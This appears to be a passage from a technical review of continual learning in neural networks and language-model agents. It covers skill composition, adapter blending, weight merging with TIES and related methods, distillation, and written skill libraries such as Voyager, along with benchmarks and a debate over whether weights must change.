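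The researchers put two blocks in front of the same input and told the model which operation came first. Average accuracy was at most 7.6% on each of the seven models they tested. When they ran the model twice, with one block each time, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Running it twice takes more computation and writes out the intermediate result, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the higher accuracy confirms that the skills themselves worked.

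An earlier paper, *Skill Neologisms* (2026), had reported more success with the same kind of block. A new skill combined well with existing skills that were absent from its training, while LoRA adapters did worst at this. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found that combining two newly learned skills depended heavily on their order. In the earlier paper's own test, accuracy was about 13% in one order and 44% to 90% in the other, a difference hidden by averaging over both orders.

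Training the blocks together helped only when they were used with the same blocks they had been trained with. The researchers retrained each skill alongside frozen partner blocks, then replaced the partners. The table gives median accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

| Partner block | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 98.0 | 95.3 |
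| A different block for the same operation | 12.7 | 0.5 |
| A block for an operation not used in training | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every replacement block scored at least 90% by itself, so the failure came from combining them. The earlier two-module example shows how this can happen. In one pair, the lower module adds the inputs and the upper module doubles the sum. In another pair, the lower module could add the inputs and multiply the sum by 10, and the upper module could multiply the result by 0.2. Both pairs give 2(x₁ + x₂), but the first pair's lower module followed by the second pair's upper module gives 0.2(x₁ + x₂), a tenth of the right answer. This happens because both lower modules compute the sum but output it at different scales.

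Repairing a pair of blocks that fails can damage the individual blocks. Training one block further on eight examples of the combined task lowered its typical accuracy on its own operation to between 1% and 23%. Replaying examples of that operation kept this accuracy at about 90% or higher. But even with much more data and replay, a block repaired to work with some partners scored 90.4% with those partners and 10.4% with a new one, up from 5.7% before the repair. The test with a new partner covered only one set of skills on the smallest model.

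Other kinds of module may combine better than soft prompts did in these results. Two soft prompts compete for influence over the same input, while adapters in different layers of one frozen base start from a common set of signals. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) relies on that common starting point. At each layer of a language model, it runs the question's average signal through every stored adapter and picks the adapter whose response is closest to its own stored average. Neighbouring layers can therefore use adapters that come from different tasks and were not trained to work together.

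A system can avoid the problem by running its skills one after another. In the robot system of Kushawaha and colleagues, a language model splits an instruction into smaller jobs, assigns each to a stored network and requests a new network only if none is suitable. Each network acts on the physical scene the previous one left, so the networks don't have to process each other's internal signals.

### Measuring reuse

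A module is reusable if it computes something that a new task needs, receives inputs like the ones it trained on, and produces outputs that the next module can use. New modules can compensate for a mismatch, as in LMC's projection phase, if the new task has enough data to train them. Reuse is most valuable when the module computes something that couldn't be learned from the new task's data alone. Otherwise, reuse may save storage but won't improve accuracy.

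The number of shared modules is therefore a poor measure of reuse. A better one is forward transfer, the improvement over a model trained on the same data without the library. The comparison should count the computation spent on discarded candidates, which made up most of the computation in MNTDP's training. It should also include a control that replaces the stored weights with random ones, as Rusu and colleagues did for progressive networks. Without that control, Liu and colleagues could have mistaken a side effect of blending for transferred knowledge.

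Researchers can test whether the library accumulates knowledge by repeating the comparison on the same unseen tasks after, say, 10, 50 and 100 earlier tasks. If it accumulates knowledge, its advantage should grow with its size. Testing new combinations of modules and replacing a module with an equally good one would show whether the modules work separately or only in the arrangement they were trained in.

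The growth of the library matters too, and it depends on the tasks as well as the method. *COMET* (2026), which describes a system for images and text, gives a simple bound for any library that adds at most one module per task and only when the task is new enough:

expected number of modules after K tasks ≤ sum over the K tasks of the probability that each one is new

If the probability that a task is new stays at 30%, the bound is 30 modules after 100 tasks and 300 after 1,000, so it grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If the probability for the kth task is instead 1/√k, the bound is about 19 modules after 100 tasks and 62 after 1,000. Storage per task then falls as the library grows, but only because a shrinking share of tasks is new.

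## Combining stored models into one

A library grows with every task, and an input may go to the wrong model. Combining the stored models into one can avoid both problems, but the tasks can then interfere with each other again. A designer can blend several adapters while keeping them all, merge their weights into a single set, or train one network to reproduce their outputs.

The two-weight model shows the risk of averaging saved copies. Its copy for task A is (1, 1) and its copy for task B is (3, 1), so their average is (2, 1). The average outputs 3 on task A, where the first copy correctly outputs 2, and 2 on task B, where the second copy correctly outputs 3.

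### Blending adapters

AdapterFusion, which Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an adapter for each task separately. For a new task, it freezes these adapters and learns how much of each to use. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each layer compares the base model's signal h with the output zᵢ of every adapter:

weight of adapter i = exp(Qh · Kzᵢ) / Σ exp(Qh · Kzⱼ), summed over all adapters j

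output of the layer = Σ (weight of adapter i) · Vzᵢ

Training on the new task updates only the matrices Q, K and V. The weights depend on the input, so different inputs can draw on different adapters, but every adapter has to run for every input.

LoraHub, from Huang and colleagues, is simpler. It picks LoRA adapters at random, gives each a single coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients on a few labelled examples of the new task without computing gradients. The coefficients are the same for every input, so the system can combine the adapters once and run the result as a single adapter. Dinh and colleagues point out that both methods need adapters that share a base model.

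Liu and colleagues tested LoraHub on their 62 tasks with 30 public adapters. It averaged 56.3%, compared with 46.7% for the base model and 65.7% for a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. Adding that new adapter to the blend raised LoraHub's score to 66.3%. Adapters trained on closely related tasks gave an advantage, but it disappeared as the researchers removed the most relevant ones. Blending therefore seems to help only if the library already contains an adapter for a task very close to the new one.

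*Brainstacks* blends adapters for each prompt. In its largest experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a language model, has separate groups of frozen adapters for chat, code, mathematics, medicine and reasoning. To train the router, the system measures the loss on a known answer with each group switched on alone. It then builds a combination, adding a group only if this lowers the loss by more than 0.01. The router learns mainly from these combinations and less from the domain labels.

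For 32 of 33 medical prompts, the best combination was the chat and mathematics adapters, without the medical ones. On one prompt, this combination lowered the loss from 1.41 to 0.42. *Brainstacks* concludes that adapters learn general skills, such as structuring an answer or reasoning with numbers, more than facts about their domain.

At least part of this result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the chat adapters better matched the style of the expected answers. The medical prompts came from a set of short flashcards, which the project had dropped from the medical adapters' training data in favour of exam questions, research questions and long chains of reasoning. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. On two medical benchmarks of 200 questions each, the blended system scored 3.5 points below the base model on one and 3 points above it on the other, and both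 differences are within the range of chance. The result is still a good reason to choose adapters by testing them rather than by their names, which can be misleading.

Using every adapter at once brought interference back. In a smaller experiment with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, adding the mathematics adapters raised the loss on code from 0.82 to 1.45 and the loss on medical questions from 1.23 to 1.98, even though the older adapters had not changed. The system's gradient projection, which is meant to prevent this, helped only slightly, as the final losses without it were 1.51 and 2.07.

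### Task arithmetic and TIES

Merging combines the weights once, after which the system can run without the originals. A common method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. It represents what each stored model learned by a task vector, the difference between that model's weights and the base model's:

task vector i = weights of stored model i − base weights

merged weights = base weights + λ · (sum of the task vectors)

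The number λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With n models and λ = 1/n, the result is the plain average of their weights.

Suppose the base model's two weights, w₁ and w₂, are both zero. Task 1 has input (2, 1) and target 5, and task 2 has input (2, −1) and target 10. Training separately on each task gives the weights (2, 1) and (4, −2), which are also the task vectors because the base weights are zero. Both tasks raise w₁, but task 1 raises w₂ while task 2 lowers it.

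TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats such disagreements differently:

1. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, it compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative ones and keeps the sign with the larger total.
3. It averages only the changes that have this sign, ignoring the others.

With so few weights, we can skip the first step. For w₁, TIES averages 2 and 4 to get 3. For w₂, the change of −2 outweighs the change of 1, so TIES uses −2 alone.

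| | Weights | Output on task 1 (target 5) | Output on task 2 (target 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors added, λ = 1 | (6, −1) | 11 | 13 |
| Task vectors averaged, λ = ½ | (3, −0.5) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| TIES | (3, −2) | 4 | 8 |
| Joint training | (3.75, −2.5) | 5 | 10 |

TIES produces the weights closest to those found by joint training, but it completely discards task 1's change to w₂ and has a larger error on task 1 than the averaged model.

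Opposite signs don't always mean that two tasks conflict. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with targets 4 and 2. The task vectors are then (2, 2) and (1, −1), and their sum, (3, 1), solves both tasks exactly. TIES discards the second task's change to w₂ and gets (1.5, 2), which outputs 3.5 on the first task and −0.5 on the second. The sum works here because the inputs are at right angles, which is also the condition under which training on one task doesn't disturb the other. TIES uses only the weights, so it can't distinguish opposite signs that reflect a conflict from those that don't.

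### Why the starting point matters

Merging assumes that a weight in a given position does a similar job in every model. Two networks trained from different random weights can learn the same features in different hidden units. If one network detects edges with its first hidden unit and colour with its second, while the other does the reverse, averaging produces two units that each mix edges with colour. Networks fine-tuned from the same base model usually keep their features in the same positions. Liu and colleagues explain that such networks lie in a connected region of low loss, so models with weights between theirs often work too.

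A shared base model isn't always enough for LoRA, because each adapter normally starts with its own random A matrix. If a system averages the A and B matrices of two adapters separately, the result is

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine one adapter's B with the other's A, although these matrices were never trained together. If both adapters have the same A, the result is exactly the average of the two adapters.

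Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, use a shared starting point to merge adapters as tasks arrive. Their method, SLAO, starts the adapter for each new task from the previous task's trained adapter. It copies B and replaces A with perpendicular directions that span the same space. After training on task i, it keeps the new A and updates the merged B:

merged B = old merged B + (new B − old merged B) / √i

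At the fourth task, for instance, the merged B moves halfway towards the new B. The system needs to store only the merged adapter and the latest one, however many tasks it has learned.

Qiao and Mahdavi tested SLAO with the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on a short series of text classification tasks, a series of 15 language tasks, and a more varied set that included dialogue and summarisation. The table gives average scores in per cent over different task orders. The earlier method SAPT-LoRA keeps all its adapters and generates examples of old tasks.

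| | Text classification | 15 tasks | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |
| SLAO | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| SLAO, each adapter from a random start | 65.7 | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| One adapter trained on each task in turn | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| SAPT-LoRA | 81.1 | 81.9 | 50.9 |

SLAO nearly matched joint training on the short series but scored 8 points below it on the varied tasks. When initialized randomly, it did worse than ordinary sequential training on two of the three benchmarks. This fits the equation above, because in that case SLAO combines B matrices from many tasks with an A matrix from only the latest one.

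SLAO therefore depends on each adapter continuing from the last. This is closer to averaging the stages of one long training run than to merging a library of independent adapters. SAPT-LoRA's higher scores suggest that keeping the adapters and replaying old tasks can be worth the extra storage. SAPT-LoRA also beat joint training, so the joint training score is not an upper limit here.

### What happens as more models arrive

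*Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) merges image models that were fine-tuned separately from the same base, CLIP. Its method, OPCM, adds one model at a time. It removes the part of each new task vector that overlaps with the main directions of the changes merged so far, adds the rest, and rescales the total so that the merged model stays about as far from the base as a single fine-tuned model.

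Lin and Kang (2026) use the same task sequences in *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*. Their method, ODE-M, moves the merged model towards the new one in small steps. It uses 1,024 stored examples from the tasks so far to reduce the part of each step that would raise the loss. If all the tasks matter equally, it stops 1/k of the way along the path for the kth task. This works like a running average, so early and late models have about the same influence.

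The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest of the three CLIP models.

| | Small, 8 tasks | Small, 14 tasks | Small, 20 tasks | Large, 8 tasks | Large, 14 tasks | Large, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1 | 56.9 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Separate models | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| One model trained on each task in turn | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 90.0 | 70.9 | 77.7 |
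| Plain average | 66.3 | 65.4 | 61.1 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 71.1 |
| TIES, one model at a time | 49.0 | 66.2 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 68.3 |
| OPCM | 75.5 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| ODE-M | 79.6 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 85.8 | 81.1 |

Merged models get much worse as the number of tasks grows, while the performance of separate models hardly changes. On the small model, ODE-M kept 74% of the separate models' improvement over the base when there were eight tasks, and 34% when there were 20. On the large model, it kept 78% with eight tasks and 56% with 20. Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for changes that don't interfere with each other.

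Dilution also contributes to the decline. Tang and colleagues found that the task vectors of different tasks are nearly at right angles, so the sum of n vectors of equal length is about √n times as long as each one. To keep the merged model near the base, OPCM divides the sum by about √n, which leaves each task's change at 35% of its original strength with eight tasks and 22% with 20. A plain average leaves 12.5% and 5%. Adding the changes at full strength would avoid this dilution, but with 20 tasks the merged model would be about 4.5 times as far from the base as any of the stored models, and merging may not work at that distance.

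With eight tasks, training one model on each task in turn did better than any merging method, including ODE-M. Sequential training also beat OPCM on the large model with 20 tasks. Although sequential training causes forgetting, merging is therefore not always better, but it is useful when someone has only the finished models and not the training data. ODE-M doesn't fully fit that case because it needs stored examples. With only eight examples, its accuracy on the small model's eight tasks fell to 62.8%, below the plain average.

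Backward transfer can make merging look safer than it is. It compares the final merged model with the merged model just after each task was added, so it misses accuracy lost when the task was first merged. With 14 tasks, TIES had a backward transfer of +1.9 points on the small model, but its accuracy was 23 points below that of the separate models because much of the loss had occurred as each task was added.

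Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, found that in long sequences the weights each new model starts training from matter more than the merging rule. They adapted CLIP models to 41 datasets, normally in 20 steps, and used 22 other datasets to test whether the models kept their general abilities. On a combined measure of adaptation and retention, training every model from the original base and merging them all scored 54.6% at best, while one model trained in sequence with replay scored 59.1%. Adding replay to the merging method raised its score to 58.2%, and giving more weight to recent models raised it to 58.9%.

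The best strategy kept a running average of the weights. Each new model started from this average, trained on the new data, and then updated the average, which was also the version to deploy. Udandarao and colleagues tried seven merging rules with this strategy, including TIES, and found no significant difference between them. With more computation, the running average's results approached those of joint training.

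In sequences of 50 and 100 steps, the running average kept improving, while other strategies fell sharply near the end. This may not contradict the decline with OPCM and ODE-M, because the experiments differ in two ways. Each model in the running average builds on the previous ones, whereas the separate CLIP models in the table all started from the same base. Udandarao and colleagues measured accuracy on all 41 datasets from the beginning, so the score can rise simply because the model has trained on more of them.

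### Distilling several models into one

Distillation combines the stored models' outputs rather than their weights. It trains a new network, the student, to give the same outputs as the stored models, its teachers. In the two-weight model, the student learns to output 2 for task A's input, like the first saved copy, and 3 for task B's input, like the second. Its weights end at (3, −1), which solves both tasks, whereas averaging the copies gave (2, 1).

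The student needs inputs from every task, though not the original labels. If two teachers give different answers to the same input, the student also needs the task identity, or it will get at least one of the answers wrong.

Progress and Compress, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, distils one task at a time and needs only two networks, a knowledge base and an active network. In the "progress" phase, the active network learns the new task and can use features from the frozen knowledge base, much like a new column in a progressive network. In the "compress" phase, the active network stays fixed while the knowledge base trains on

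loss = mismatch with the active network's answers + penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier tasks

The active network is then free to learn the next task, so the system stays the same size.

The penalty is a form of elastic weight consolidation and has the same weakness. Because it uses only the diagonal of the importance matrix, the knowledge base can end up wrong on both the old task and the new one, as the two-weight model did. Nothing is forgotten while the active network learns the new task, but forgetting can still occur when the knowledge base absorbs what that network learned.

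Distilling a whole library at once would avoid that penalty if inputs from every task were available. *Brainstacks* proposes this as future work but warns that a student often performs worse than a teacher that routes inputs among specialised parts, because the student can't reproduce the routing. Another option is to train the student on its own answers, as in self-distillation, with each stored adapter as the teacher for its own task. But training would still change weights that the tasks share, so the student's answers on earlier tasks could change too.

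### A fixed size, but no guarantee

Merging saves a lot of space if the library holds full copies of a model. It saves much less with adapters, which are already small, so storage alone is rarely a good reason to merge them.

Not needing a router is a more useful gain, but merging doesn't always remove the need for task identity. Tang and colleagues' merged model keeps a separate output layer for each task, so it still needs the task identity to select one. Even then, the best merged model in the table lost 12 to 23 points with 20 tasks compared with separate models. ContLoRA lost 3 to 13 points when it had to choose among its adapters without task identity, compared with the version that received it. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a router's mistakes can lose fewer points than merging does.

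Merging also gives up the guarantee that old answers stay the same, because each new merge changes the weights that every earlier task uses. *BACAM* (2026), which merges models that act over many steps, points out that damage at any stage can accumulate through the later ones. It therefore tries to limit changes in the model's behaviour as well as in its weights. This requires unlabelled examples from the earlier tasks and access to their environments, which a company may no longer have.

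An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the original adapters on disk and using the merged model only for tasks where it performs about as well as the original adapter. If a later merge hurts performance on one of those tasks, the operator can switch that task back to its own adapter or rebuild the merged model without the new adapter. Both options require the original adapters, because the merged weights don't record which changes came from which task.

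## Skills and notes stored outside the network

The entries in a library can be plain-language notes or short programs instead of weights. A language model with frozen weights reads them when it needs them. Hou and colleagues point out that classical continual learning assumed that models learn during training, before anyone uses them, store what they learn in their weights, and update those weights using gradients. A written library needs none of these assumptions. Most such libraries are for agents, systems in which a language model acts step by step, for instance by running code, and sees the result of each step.

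### How a skill library grows

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early example for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Their agent uses GPT-4, whose weights they could not access, so everything it learns has to go into its library. The cycle works as follows:

1. **Attempt.** GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation and writes a program for it. The game runs the program and returns error messages and observations, such as a shortage of planks, and GPT-4 revises the program.
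2. **Save.** A separate GPT-4 agent judges whether the program achieved the task. If it did, Voyager saves the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moves on to another task.
3. **Index.** GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and a text model turns this into a list of numbers that serves as the program's address in the library.
4. **Retrieve.** For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines this with information about the state of the game and looks up the five programs whose descriptions match best.
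5. **Combine.** Voyager puts those programs into GPT-4's prompt, and the new program can call them. A program for making a shovel could call an older one for making sticks, for example.
6. **Revise or delete.** Some later systems also rewrite old entries or filter out unreliable ones.

When Wang and colleagues stopped checking programs before saving them, the number of different items the agent discovered fell by 73%. GPT-4, which did the checking, sometimes misjudged the result, for instance by failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. An error like that loses a good program, but approving a bad one could be worse, because later programs may call it.

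### What Voyager's library contributed

Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Without its library, it tended to stop making progress in the later stages. The library made little difference to how soon Voyager made simple tools. It made stone tools after 11 rounds with the library and nine without it, and iron tools after 21 rounds with it and 29 without. It made diamond tools only with the library, in one run out of three.

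Wang and colleagues also moved the agent to a new world, emptied its inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. The table gives the average number of rounds needed, with successes out of three attempts in brackets. AutoGPT, another agent, splits a goal into smaller ones.

| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
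| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |

The library reduced the number of rounds by about a third, a clear case of forward transfer. AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 attempts with the library and in none without it, so the programs were useful to an agent that hadn't written them. But Minecraft suits this kind of library unusually well, because agents need simple tools to get the materials for advanced ones, such as an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

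*CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that keeps notes in plain language. The agent was tested in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with tasks such as growing a plant. Notes from earlier tasks raised its initial score on new tasks by 13 points, and updating the notes while it practised those tasks added another 7.

### Old failures and easier repairs

Retrieval selects stored skills or notes much as a router selects stored models, and it can fail in the same ways. Duplicates can lower performance as well as waste space. If Voyager's library held six nearly identical programs for collecting wood, five of them could fill all five places for retrieved programs in the prompt and leave out the program the agent needs.

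*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of retrieval in an agent that repairs code. Over 12 rounds, the agent works on several recurring families of tasks. It tests each proposed skill by running it, stores the accepted ones by family, and retrieves a skill only for the family it came from. One comparison changed only the range of tasks for which the agent could retrieve each skill, keeping the proposed skills, the decisions to accept them and the completed tasks the same. That range determined whether a skill that helped its own family raised or lowered overall performance. ContLoRA had a similar problem when its router sent images to the wrong frozen adapter.

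Keeping skills within their family prevents this harm, but it also prevents one family from helping another, as with separately trained adapters. In the runs with Qwen models, all 63 accepted skills became new entries in the library. These runs are evidence that the agent can accumulate skills, but apparently not that it can improve existing ones.

Entries can also go out of date or be wrong from the start. A saved program stops working if the game's developers rename a function it calls. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's effective state keeps changing even when its weights are frozen, because it compresses its history, revises facts and searches a growing store. An agent with frozen weights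 may therefore answer the same question differently at different times.

Entries are much easier to repair than adapters because people can read them. If the 300 adapters with the outdated tax deadline had been notes, a text search would have found most of them in seconds but missed those that only implied the date. A new base model can also use the old notes immediately, whereas adapters usually need retraining.

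The new model still has to be good enough to use the stored skills and notes. Voyager discovered 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did, so a library written by a strong model may not help a weak one much. Wang and colleagues' test with AutoGPT doesn't show whether this is true, because both agents used GPT-4. Text also takes more compute to use than an adapter, since the model has to process each retrieved entry every time.

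### AgentCL and the relations between tasks

An agent can't benefit from experience unrelated to its next task, so *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how the tasks in a sequence are related. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, which isn't guaranteed in its naive streams.

The first pass through a stream of tasks measures plasticity, which is whether experience helps the agent as it goes along. A second pass tests stability, which is whether the agent can still use what it learned. Tasks from outside the stream test whether the benefit generalises.

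Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page that collects published results, lists the following percentage accuracies on programming tasks. Shu and colleagues designed MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones. The other six are existing memory designs.

| | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
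|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

On the naive stream, no memory design beat the agent without memory, and DC-RS lost more than nine points. On the compositional stream, MemProbe gained 22 points, but three of the seven designs did slightly or clearly worse than no memory. The comparison needed both streams because most of these designs would have looked equally useless on loosely related tasks, and closely related tasks alone would have hidden the harm that memory can do.

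The gains also seem to depend on the tasks being closely related to the stored experience. The best programming score on tasks outside the stream was 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one, so practice on related tasks gave almost no advantage there. On the second pass, the best score was 64.6%, slightly below the first pass's best, although the agents had already seen every task. Shu and colleagues conclude that gains outside the compositional streams are often limited and that memory can make performance worse.

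### Continual Learning Bench and the gain from experience

A strong model may do well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates initial ability from learning in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden structure that the model can't know from pretraining but can work out as it goes.

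In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those 15 that it doesn't use. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

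Asawa and colleagues run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every question. They then calculate

gain = reward with experience − reward without it

normalised gain = gain / (highest possible reward − reward without experience)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries without experience but six with it. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%.

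The simplest system in the comparison keeps the whole history in the model's context, the text available to it while answering. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a written playbook after each problem. Claude Code, a coding agent, keeps one long conversation and condenses it when necessary. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

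| System | Model | Normalised gain, % | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

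With the notepad, Sonnet gained more than twice as much from experience as GPT-5.4, but it started from a lower level and so earned no more reward overall. Ranking the models by reward alone would not show this difference in learning.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Its gain was larger than those of the notepad and ACE, but equal to Mem0's when both used the same model. The benchmark favours keeping everything because its sequences contain only tens of problems. A library becomes more useful when the history is too long for the model to read.

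Agents were better at remembering observations than at working out general rules. In one sequence, they had to use 90 scans to map radio transmitters, some of which fell silent for long periods. When Sonnet had its whole history, it improved steadily because it could still report transmitters it had seen earlier. It learned almost nothing on the disease studies, and Asawa and colleagues think misleading correlations hindered the systems.

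After the environment changed, ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no gain on the first problem, so most of their improvement came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most knowledge but adapted less well to new information. Notes are easy to edit, but an agent must first notice which ones need editing, and agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

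### Do the weights have to change?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" for language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. *dwarkesh patel on continual learning* quotes his analogy with learning the saxophone. In it, a student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. Patel thinks nobody would learn to play the saxophone this way, no matter how refined the instructions became.

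Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay for training that builds particular skills into models, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job.

The saxophone analogy is too strong for skills that can be written down. A student can't learn to play a piece just by reading about it, but an agent can run a saved program exactly as before, and Voyager's library helped even an agent that hadn't written it. The analogy fits better when a skill is hard to describe. The benchmarks support Patel's broader concern, since the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. In *AhaBench* (2026), which varies an agent's experience before a fixed test, experience raised one model's score by 12.6 points, but every model lost much of its gain from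 hints once the hints were removed. These results don't show that changing the weights would work better.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel later in 2025 in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it "actually doesn't matter for the trajectory of AI progress" because, as quoted in Transformer, "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Longer contexts might be one way to get there. According to Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

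The success of plain history in Continual Learning Bench somewhat supports Lambert, because it needs no new learning method. But more capable models did not necessarily learn more from experience. With the whole history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the Claude models could be chance, but the confidence intervals for the Gemini models don't overlap. These results suggest that scaling may not improve this ability automatically. Lambert's claim is a forecast, though, and these models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so later models could still prove him right.

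Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build networks that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says, "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase." Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating.

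The agents' trouble with changing databases fits that hypothesis but doesn't prove that the updates have to go into the weights. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But that method preserves the network's ability to learn, not its old knowledge, so his claim goes well beyond Dohare and colleagues' results.

Keeping the weights fixed also has a safety advantage. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after release. A growing library can change an agent's behaviour too, but people can inspect its entries and remove the harmful ones.

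Written storage currently seems better for facts and procedures that fit into text or code, because it avoids the kind of damage that learning twenty invented facts did to Qwen3-4B. The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills that are hard to describe or would take too much text to read each time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel, suggests using memory and small adapters for gradual changes and periodically fine-tuning the whole system.

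Neither AgentCL nor Continual Learning Bench has yet compared written memory with weight updates. A fair comparison would give two copies of one model the same sequence of tasks and the same computing budget. One copy would keep notes and the other would train on its experience, with replay to limit forgetting. Testing both on old tasks, related new tasks and unrelated ones would show which abilities each method improves or harms.
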